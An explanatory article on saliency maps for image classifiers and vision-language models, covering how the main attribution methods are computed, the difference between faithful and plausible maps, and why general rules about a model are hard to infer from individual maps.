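# Saliency maps for vision models, and why general rules are hard to infer from them

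## What is a saliency map, and what is a rule about a model?

A saliency map is an image-sized array of numbers that records how much each pixel or region of one image influenced a computer vision model's output for that image. People also call it a heatmap, because software usually displays it as a layer of colour over the original image, with the most influential regions brightest. Another common name is attribution map, because the number assigned to a pixel is called its attribution. Engineers use saliency maps to see what a model relied on when it labelled a photograph. After looking through a handful of maps, they often draw a conclusion about how the model decides in general. A map can describe its own image well and still give poor support for such a conclusion.

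### Classifiers and their maps

Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number, called a class score, for each class it can name. A classifier for the ImageNet challenge, a standard contest in labelling photographs, takes a 224 by 224 colour photograph as 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, and returns 1,000 class scores. Classifiers usually then normalise the raw scores into something like probabilities that sum to one, as *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes, and people use "class score" for the value before or after that conversion. The difference can matter, since the probability of "wolf" may rise only because the score for "husky" fell. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this as their reason for using raw scores to generate pictures typical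 of a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, one of the first papers on saliency maps for deep networks.

A saliency method takes an image and a classifier and returns an array with the image's height and width, following the formal definition in *Saliency-Bench* (2023). The map also depends on which class is being explained. A photograph of a dog on a sofa has one map for "dog" and another for "sofa", and a map can even be computed for "teapot", which isn't in the picture. *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that users normally get only the map for the class the model predicted.

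In vision science, "saliency map" has an older meaning. Koch and Ullman proposed the saliency map in 1985 as part of a model of human attention, and Itti and Koch (2001) describe it as a two-dimensional map of how conspicuous each location in a scene is. *A model of saliency-based visual attention for rapid scene analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) turned the idea into a working system that combined image features into a single map and then selected locations in order of decreasing saliency. Later systems of this type, such as the neural network in *Contextual Encoder-Decoder Network for Visual Saliency Prediction* (2019), predict which parts of a scene will reliably attract people's eyes.

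Those older maps don't involve a classifier. A red balloon over a grey field is salient in the older sense to almost anyone who looks at the picture, but its influence on a classifier depends on the classifier and on the class. The two kinds of map also differ in how researchers can check them. An eye tracker records where people looked, so researchers can compare the prediction with the recording. There is no such ground truth for explanations of a neural network's output, and the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* treats this as the big problem with all such methods. Researchers do sometimes compare models' saliency maps with people's eye fixations, as *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) did on two random sets of 160 images.

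### Local explanations, global explanations and rules

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021), a review of more than 50 earlier surveys, distinguishes local explanations from global ones. A local explanation, such as a saliency map, accounts for a single output ("Why was this example classified as a car?"), while a global explanation accounts for the model and its logic as a whole.

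A rule is a general statement about a model that predicts its output on images nobody has examined yet. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "wolf", and the saliency map for "wolf" is brightest over the snow behind the animal. "This map is brightest over the snow" is an observation about one photograph, and it stays true whatever the model does with the next one. "The model labels an animal 'wolf' if there is snow and something else if there isn't" is a rule. It predicts that the model will label a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf on grass something else, which can be tested with new photographs. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier that behaved roughly this way.

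People go from an observation to a rule without noticing. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) point out in *ExSum* that nobody concludes a classifier is accurate from one correct example, because a random guesser between two labels is right half the time. People count successes over a test set instead, but they tend to skip this step with explanations. Zhou and colleagues did the count for a language model that labels sentences as positive or negative. In one sentence the word "memorable" had the highest attribution, 0.48, which suggested that very positive words contribute strongly in general. They stated this precisely as a rule that any word more positive than "memorable" has an attribution between 0.48 and 1. The rule applied to 1.6% of the words in the corpus and was correct for 3.1% of those. To make it correct about 90% of the time, they had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which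 rules out little except clearly negative values.

This example used text, and the statement predicted attributions, whereas a rule about a model should predict outputs. Still, the mistake was generalising from one case, and there is no obvious reason why that would be safer with images.

### Why people want rules

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) attributes all demand for explanations to a mismatch between test accuracy, which developers optimise, and the consequences of using the model in the world. If test accuracy captured everything people cared about, a rule about a model might be interesting but would have little practical use.

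The best-known mismatch is the shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations that matter. A watermark that happens to appear on most pictures of one class would be a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues measured the effect of shortcuts in a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94.0% of held-out posts, but the explanations highlighted words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, accuracy fell to 57.3%. A second classifier, trained after many such words were removed, was right on only 88.6% of the held-out posts but 69.0% of the web pages, so a team that chose by test accuracy would have deployed the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

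A rule can also let people foresee a failure. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues in which a model of pneumonia deaths assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because those patients received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, it would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low. A doctor can foresee this failure more easily from the rule "asthma lowers the predicted risk" than from an explanation of any single patient's prediction.

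Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trust in one prediction from trust in a model, which matters when deciding whether to deploy it. A local explanation may be enough for a doctor reading one scan, but a hospital buying the system has to judge how it will handle scans that do not exist yet. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports interviews with engineers who went through several rounds of choosing images and generating maps. Whenever a map looked unreasonable, they had to decide whether it was noise or a sign of a wider weakness. One wished for time to check the maps "for every case", and another said that showing a model's pros and cons this way is "cherry picking, in many cases".

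### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model uses, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for language models and complained that many papers blur it, but it applies unchanged to images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) gives a demanding definition for saliency maps, in which a faithful map identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

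An edge detector can produce a plausible saliency map that is not faithful. It is a simple program that draws a line wherever the colour in a picture changes sharply. Given a photograph of a husky, it traces the ears, muzzle and legs, and most people would accept the result as a saliency map for "husky". But the result cannot be faithful, because no classifier was used to make it.

The opposite case, a faithful map that looks wrong, is harder to establish. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which concerns models that answer questions about images, gives an example where people attended to the players on a court while the map highlighted the court's surface and lines. The model answered correctly. The map fits this case if it is accurate, but a mismatch with human attention cannot by itself settle whether it is. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) describes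 a similar choice between two methods. One gave better-looking maps bounded tightly to the fingers, and the other gave maps that covered the whole hand and spilled over its edge. The researchers judged the broad maps more accurate, reasoning that their network gathers evidence from the whole hand, and used those for their analysis.

A person looking at a saliency map can assess only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They are also wary of treating an explanation's usefulness as evidence that it is faithful. For example, a system could highlight random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would get better at catching errors, even though the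 highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think it is pointless to ask whether a method is faithful or not. Any explanation simplifies, so someone can always find an input for which it is wrong. They ask instead whether the method is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given neighbourhood of inputs. That seems right, but it is a problem for anyone looking for a rule, because a rule has to hold across many neighbourhoods.

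### Lipton's warning

Even a faithful saliency map is, in Lipton's words, "a local explanation only". He warned in 2016 that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. He contrasted such maps with linear models, which capture global relationships between inputs and outputs.

In a linear classifier, the class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, plus a constant, and the weights are the same for every image. If the weight on the top-left pixel is 0.3, raising that pixel by one unit raises the score by 0.3 in any image. The weights are therefore enough to predict how the score responds to any change in any image. A deep network has no such fixed weights, and Simonyan and colleagues derive their map from a linear approximation that holds only near one image.

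A toy model with two pixels shows how a saliency map can change with the image. Each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the class score is the product of the two values. If the left pixel is 0.5 and the right pixel is 0.1, a small change in the left pixel changes the score by 0.1 times that amount, and a small change in the right pixel changes it by 0.5 times that amount. An accurate map of these sensitivities is therefore brightest on the right. If only the right pixel changes, to 0.9, the sensitivities become 0.9 for the left pixel and 0.5 for the right, so an accurate map is now brightest on the left.

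Lipton hedged his claim with "may" and offered no experiment to support it. In a real photograph, one pixel among tens of thousands probably has little effect most of the time. *Saliency Maps* cites work in which small changes to an image left the prediction intact but highlighted very different pixels. The researchers chose those changes adversarially, though, so the result doesn't show how often such jumps happen in ordinary use. These caveats hardly help someone who wants a rule, because the next photograph of a wolf differs from the last one in nearly every pixel.

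Linear models are harder to interpret than the contrast suggests. Lipton notes that their weights can be fragile. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Images pose a more basic problem. The weight on the top-left pixel applies to every image, but it is tied to a position in the frame, while snow can appear anywhere in it.

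### Three steps from a map to a rule

Someone who looks at a bright patch of snow and concludes that the model calls animals wolves when there is snow has taken three steps:

1. The map must reflect the model. If the method would have lit up the snow whatever the classifier had learned, the inference stops here.
2. The reader must identify what in the region mattered. The patch contains snow, but it is also pale and smooth, and it lies at the bottom of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues, who built their wolf classifier themselves, describe its cue as snow "or light background at the bottom", and those are different rules.
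3. The finding must hold for other images. A feature that matters near one image may be unimportant for the model at large, and the reverse can happen too, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out.

A reader can misidentify the cue even when the map is faithful. *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* points out that each user can find a different reason for the same highlighted pixels. Part of the ambiguity comes from which question the map is meant to answer. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a map that highlights fur texture, which may help explain why the model chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but not why it chose "dog" over "cat".

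Even a correctly identified cue may apply only to the images the user has seen. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) cautions that users who notice a highlighted feature do not necessarily predict the model better or reach a global understanding of it. Checking a second batch of images partly addresses this problem. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) does this with explanations built from nameable concepts instead of pixels. It splits the images on which a model shows some behaviour into two non-overlapping sets and checks whether the most frequent explanations in one set are also the most frequent in the other. In most cases they were. Such agreement is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of the model's output on a new photograph, but stronger than a guess based on five maps.

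## How is a saliency map computed?

Two saliency methods can give different maps for the same photograph, classifier and class without either being wrong, because they measure different quantities. Some methods measure how the class score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Others compare the photograph with a blank image, or hide parts of it and record how the score changes. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every such method makes assumptions, and that people who publish a heatmap should report them. Anyone inferring a rule from a map has to know which quantity it shows.

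### Gradients and SmoothGrad

The map that Simonyan and colleagues proposed in 2013 is the simplest. Write S(x) for the score that the classifier gives the chosen class on image x. The software runs the classifier on the image and then works backwards through its layers by backpropagation, the same procedure that computes slopes during training. Here the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues down to the pixels. The result is the gradient, which holds one slope ∂S/∂x for each input number: the change in the score per unit of change in that number. A colour pixel has three numbers, so Simonyan and colleagues kept the slope with the largest absolute value:

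M(pixel) = max over red, green and blue of |∂S/∂x|

If a pixel's slopes are −0.8 for red, 0.1 for green and 0.3 for blue, its attribution is 0.8, the largest absolute value. A bright spot therefore marks a pixel where a small change would raise or lower the class score a lot, though the pixel's current value may contribute nothing to that score.

Gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, looked for a reason by moving an image a very short distance in a random direction. The last image looked the same as the first to a person, and the network classified every image on the way correctly, but the slopes for a single pixel swung sharply. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image n times and average the gradients:

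SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∂S/∂x, with each slope taken at x + noise

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies changed little. The attribution is now an average slope over noisy copies of the image. They concede that nobody can tell in advance whether the speckle reflects the network or is an artefact, and they judged the results by eye. The smoothed maps are easier to read, but that doesn't show they are more accurate. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy copies contain impossible pixel values, such as darker than black, and attributes up to 12.6% of the noise left in SmoothGrad maps to these copies.

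Other methods change the backward pass. Many networks contain ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Ordinary backpropagation lets a slope through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, instead let a slope through only if the slope itself is positive. Guided backpropagation imposes both conditions. Its images are often crisp, but their values are no longer slopes of the class score. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found that for a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation produced nearly the same picture for both classes.

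### Integrated Gradients, completeness and the baseline

A slope can be zero even where an input matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a model that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

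Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of information. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies the average by how far the input moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, suppose the baseline is 0. The slope is 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and 0 as it goes from 1 to 2, so the average slope is 0.5. The input changes by 2 in total, so its attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

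Sundararajan and colleagues count the zero gradient as a failure, but it is one only if the map is meant to explain why the output differs from the output at the baseline.

Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient is zero because a small change to x around 2 leaves the output unchanged. Integrated Gradients gives 1 because the output rises by 1 between x = 0 and x = 2. Similarly, when a classifier is already certain of "husky", the ears may matter a lot relative to a blank image even though small changes to their pixels barely affect the output.

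Integrated Gradients satisfies a condition called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = S(x) − S(x′)

Completeness constrains only the total attribution, not how a method divides it among the pixels. Developers can also use it to check their arithmetic, because software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. With five steps in the example above, the slopes at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the attribution is 0.8 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value.

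The choice of baseline can change a map completely. Changing the baseline in the example to 1 reduces the attribution of x from 1 to 0, since the output is the same at 1 and 2. In the toy classifier from the previous section, the score is the product of two pixel values, so a left pixel of 0.5 and a right pixel of 0.1 give a score of 0.05. With a black baseline (both pixels 0), each pixel gets 0.025 and the map is uniform. With a white baseline (both pixels 1), the left pixel gets −0.275 and the right pixel −0.675. These add up to −0.95, which is how far the score falls from that of a white picture, and the right pixel accounts for most of the drop.

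Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and carries no signal, and for photographs they use a black image. They grant that an image of pure noise would also qualify. With a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the photograph has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and so gets an attribution of 0. Smilkov and colleagues note that methods that multiply by pixel values can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognises it perfectly. Sarpong and Commey list other options, including the average image, a blurred copy and samples from the training data. I doubt any of them is neutral for every photograph.

 

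Mathematical arguments for Integrated Gradients don't determine which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Their paper also proves four new results that single the method out from a class of alternatives.

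### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the score itself and share it out backwards, one layer at a time. Each neuron k holds an amount of relevance Rₖ and divides it among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

relevance passed from k to i = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

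Here aᵢ is the output of neuron i and wᵢₖ is the weight on its connection to k. Suppose a neuron has relevance 4 and received contributions of 3 and −1, which sum to 2. It passes back 4 × 3/2 = 6 and 4 × (−1)/2 = −2, which still sum to 4. When the process reaches the pixels, their relevances add up to the score. Positive relevance marks evidence for the class, and negative relevance evidence against it.

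The division produces very large values when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the same neuron would pass back 120 and −116. A common fix adds a small constant to the size of the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used a constant of 1 in the final layer of networks that classify tissue images, and a different rule in the convolutional layers. For the contributions of 3 and −1, a constant of 1 gives 4 and about −1.33, so a third of the relevance is lost.

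Bach and colleagues define LRP by the requirement that relevance be conserved. Several formulas meet this requirement, so two LRP maps of one image may differ because they were computed with different formulas. They may also differ because the networks are wired differently. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give the same output for every input but receive different LRP attributions. Someone studying a network's internal calculations might accept that, but it is a drawback for someone seeking a rule about outputs, since any such rule holds for both networks or for neither.

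### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of feature maps, which are small grids that record how strongly each learned feature is present at each location. Selvaraju and colleagues usually take the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer. They average the gradient over each map to get its weight, add up the weighted maps, and set negative values to zero:

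αₖ = average over all cells of ∂S/∂Aₖ

Grad-CAM = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Software then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. In VGG, a widely used network of the time, the grid has 14 by 14 cells. A map of a 224 by 224 photograph therefore contains 196 measurements for 50,176 pixels, and interpolation produces its smooth contours. If a husky's eye and the fur beside it fall in the same cell, Grad-CAM can't separate them.

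The averaging step causes a different problem, which Draelos and Carin (2020) identified in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Suppose a network has one feature map with two cells, both equal to 2. The final layer multiplies the left cell by 3 and the right cell by −1, so the score is 6 − 2 = 4. The gradients are 3 and −1, and their average is 1. Grad-CAM therefore gives both cells the value 2, although the right cell lowered the score. HiResCAM, their alternative, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps, which gives 6 and −2.

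For a network that ends in a single fully connected layer (one weighted sum of all the cells for each class), Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM recovers the terms of that sum. On 1,449 photographs, they measured a distance from the correct map of between 0.63 and 3.03 for Grad-CAM, depending on the class and network, and exactly 0 for HiResCAM. HiResCAM's distance is 0 by construction, because the correct map for these networks is the HiResCAM calculation. Chest scans offer a more informative comparison, since for two lung abnormalities Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM map could have inferred a false rule about the model.

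Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps from the two methods without knowing which method had produced which map. In 18 of the 20 object classes, they more often judged that Grad-CAM's highlight was focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps were therefore usually more plausible to people, even though they were less accurate.

The criticism does not apply to standard ResNet and DenseNet classifiers. These networks average each feature map before the final layer, so every cell of a map has the same gradient and the two methods give identical maps. In networks with several fully connected layers at the end, such as VGG, neither method comes with a guarantee.

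### Occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP

The remaining classic methods need no access to the network's interior. They change the image and observe the score. Occlusion, which Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trace to Zeiler and Fergus, slides a patch over the photograph and records the drop:

occlusion(patch) = S(x) − S(x with the patch covered)

RISE covers many random parts of the image at once. Each random mask m has the value 1 where it shows the image and 0 where it hides it, and a pixel's attribution is the average score of the masked images that show it:

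RISE(pixel) = Σ S(x masked by m) × m(pixel) / Σ m(pixel)

LIME is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced alongside their wolf classifier. It divides the image into regions of similar colour, hides random combinations of them, and fits a linear formula to the resulting scores:

S ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

where zₖ is 1 if region k is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The fitted weights are the attributions. LIME normally counts images with few hidden regions more heavily in the fit.

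SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. If all regions start hidden and are revealed one by one, the attribution of region i is the rise in the score when it appears, averaged over all possible orders. These attributions satisfy completeness.

A small example shows how far these numbers can diverge. A picture has two patches of snow and one of grass, and each patch can fade from hidden (0) to fully visible (1). The score is s₁ + s₂ − s₁s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the visibilities of the snow patches. It is 1 if at least one snow patch is fully visible and 0 if both are hidden, and the grass has no effect. With all three patches visible, and with every combination counted equally for LIME and RISE, the attributions are:

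| Method | Each snow patch | Grass patch | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | Change in score per tiny change in the patch |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0 | Share of the difference from the hidden picture, as all patches fade in together |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | Drop in score when only this patch disappears |
| RISE | 1 | 0.75 | Average score of masked pictures that show the patch |
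| LIME | 0.5 | 0 | Weight in the best-fitting linear formula |
| SHAP | 0.5 | 0 | Average rise in score when the patch appears, over all orders |

The gradient and occlusion give snow and grass the same values here, because one visible snow patch is enough for the full score. RISE's 0.75 for grass is the average score of a randomly masked picture, so only the differences within a RISE map are meaningful. LIME's formula is 0.25 plus 0.5 for each visible snow patch. It predicts a score of 1.25 for the full picture, but the true score is 1. The table omits Grad-CAM and LRP because their values depend on how a network implements the function.

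Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree in this example but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two inputs, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3 with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

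Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for pixels, since even a 100 by 100 image has 10,000 of them and far too many possible orders to go through. Software therefore works with regions and samples the orders. It also needs a definition of "hidden". Sarpong and Commey distinguish between filling the gap with a fixed reference, filling it with content from other images regardless of what surrounds it, and averaging over content that fits the visible part. For a husky in snow, the content that fits might well be more snow, in which case hiding the snow would barely change the score, even if the classifier relies on it.

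### Display choices

Software then turns the attributions into colours. Smilkov and colleagues found that this step can strongly affect the impression a map makes, and a viewer usually can't tell from the map how the colours were chosen.

A saliency map can keep the signs of its values or show only their absolute values. On ImageNet, Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from absolute values. They suggest that the sign of a slope depends on context, since brightening a dark ball on a light background has the opposite effect to brightening a white ball on a dark one. But absolute values can hide structure. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the edges of the lesions had positive attributions and the interiors had negative ones. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. With absolute values,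 the edge and interior could have merged into one bright spot, which would suggest a different rule.

A few pixels often have much larger gradients than the rest, and if the colour scale covers their full range, the map may be almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap values at the 99th percentile. In a 224 by 224 map, this gives about 500 pixels the same maximum colour, even if their original values differ widely. Some methods also multiply the attributions by the pixel values, which can add an edge from the photograph to a map that had none there.

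Many programs then rescale each map separately to run from 0 to 1. If the largest attribution is 0.9 in one map and 0.009 in another, both peaks get the same bright red. A viewer comparing the maps can't tell from the colours that the influence was a hundred times weaker in the second, and might count both as equal support for a rule.

### Maps for vision transformers

Researchers developed the methods described so far mostly between 2013 and 2017, largely on convolutional classifiers. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, attention weights set how much information each token takes from each of the others. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion work on transformers without changes, since they need only inputs, outputs and slopes.

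Other methods use the attention weights. Attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers to estimate how much of each patch reaches the output. Schinagl and colleagues warn that attention-based methods may neglect the other routes through the network. LeGrad uses the gradient of the score with respect to the attention weights. Further methods remove patches and measure the effect. Like Grad-CAM, methods that work on patches produce a coarse map that needs enlarging, because a 224 by 224 pixel image has only 14 by 14 patches.

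Schinagl and colleagues' own method trains a second network, the explainer, to draw the maps. During training, the explainer produces a map for an image, and the software removes the image's pixels in order of attribution, most important first. In a parallel run, it adds them to a blank image in the same order. The explainer is trained to make the classifier's probability for the class fall quickly in the first run and rise quickly in the second. Sorting pixels has no useful gradient, so the training uses a smooth approximation of sorting. Once trained, the explainer produces a map with pixel-level detail in one pass, and a few optional steps can adjust it to the specific image.

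The two training measures depend only on how a map ranks the pixels, so the map's values show which pixels matter more, but not by how much. The explainer learned from many other images, so without the optional steps, its map is a prediction of which pixels matter to the classifier and could be wrong on an unusual photograph.

### Maps for models that output text

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and writes text in reply, so there is no fixed list of classes to explain. It writes the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A saliency map usually explains the score of one token, given the image, the prompt and the text so far. Selvaraju and colleagues noted in 2016 that the score in Grad-CAM could belong to a word in a caption or to the answer to a question.

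Each token's map depends on the words before it. Once a model has written "a dog on a", the text alone may make "sofa" likely, and the image may add little. To get one map for the whole reply, a person has to choose how to combine the token maps.

Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, compute token maps without any extra run of the model. A transformer builds the state from which it predicts the next token by adding up contributions from its layers. Some of these come straight from earlier tokens through attention, including the tokens that represent image patches. The direct contribution of patch p to the score of token t is:

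cₚ = Σ over layers and attention heads of (attention weight on p) × (what the head reads from p) × (effect of that on the score of t)

An attention head is one of several parallel attention units in a layer. The method sets negative contributions to zero and arranges the results in the same layout as the patches. It leaves out indirect influence, such as when a patch affects another token, which then affects the output. Gong and colleagues cite earlier findings that this influence is minor, but they accept that gradient or perturbation methods may give more faithful maps.

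Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and information from the image can reach the answer through that text. Gong and colleagues trace this route by multiplying attention weights. Suppose two reasoning tokens attend to a patch with weights of 0.3 and 0.1, and an answer token attends to those reasoning tokens with weights of 0.5 and 0.2. The patch's weight for that answer token is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.17. Gong and colleagues put these weights into the formula above and add the maps of all the answer tokens. They leave the weights unscaled so that a word with little connection to the image, such as a preposition, adds little to the total.

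They built this method for use in training. For each question, people had drawn a box around the part of the image that matters, and training rewarded the model according to how much of its map fell inside the box. After such training, a map that falls on the relevant object is weaker evidence that the model relies on that object, because the model was rewarded for producing such maps.

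## Does the map depend on what the model uses?

Some saliency methods may behave much like the edge detector that produced a convincing outline of a husky, and nobody can rule this out by looking at their maps. Researchers have therefore damaged the model or the image in a known way and checked whether the map, or the model's output, responds as it should.

### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random numbers and redrew the maps. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its map for "husky" matches the trained network's map, the map does not depend on what the network learned in training.

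In the main version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the output layer first and worked down to the input, drawing new maps at every stage. For Inception v3, a convolutional ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained.

In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the training labels instead. Their network memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They argue that if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it never explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

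They measured the similarity of two maps in several ways. Rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map by attribution and compares the two orders. It is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch in brightness, contrast and pattern. A method passes if the similarity falls.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. The maps from both failing methods barely changed, however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomized.

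The rank correlation for Integrated Gradients dropped to zero almost at once when the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several stages. This happens because the method multiplies by pixel values, which leaves black pixels at 0, so even random slopes produce a digit-shaped map for a picture of a white digit on black. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) also found that multiplying by the input carries the structure of the image into the map regardless of the weights.

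A picture's outlines can get into a map even without multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds up the outputs. Each pixel away from the border contributes to nine filter results, and its slope is the sum of the filter weights for whichever of the nine are positive. In a patch of even sky, all nine results are equal, so either all the weights count or none do, and neighbouring pixels have the same slope. Near an edge, some results are positive and others aren't, which changes the slope, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

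### What the replies changed

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a method can fail a sanity check because of the images chosen. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network has nothing else to respond to, so even a good method might give similar maps for both.

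They designed tasks without this problem. For one, they split the classes into two groups and placed a small photograph from each side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. They trained a network to name only the object from the first group, here the espresso, so the baboon was irrelevant to the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one. In another task, a network had to say whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Guided backpropagation again gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks.

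Guided backpropagation maps can therefore depend on the model. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence was a set of example maps, which is enough to refute the claim that they never do. These examples are less reassuring for someone with an ordinary photograph of one centred object. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps for such photographs hardly changed, so the user would see much the same map if the classifier had learned nothing.

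Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with the passes as well. SSIM includes this factor for each pair of patches A and B:

(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where C is a small constant. If both patches contain unrelated noise, their covariance is about 0 and so is the factor. A method that draws random speckle would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of their success in the test may come from the speckle.

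The order of randomisation matters too. If the lower layers of a network do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights in the upper layers can make the output respond to it. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake dark both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. If two groups contain the same number of activations but one group is ten times as strong, Binder and colleagues' formula gives only about a 3% chance that the weaker group contributes more to the next neuron.

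Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a saliency map that changed completely would have overstated how much the network had changed.

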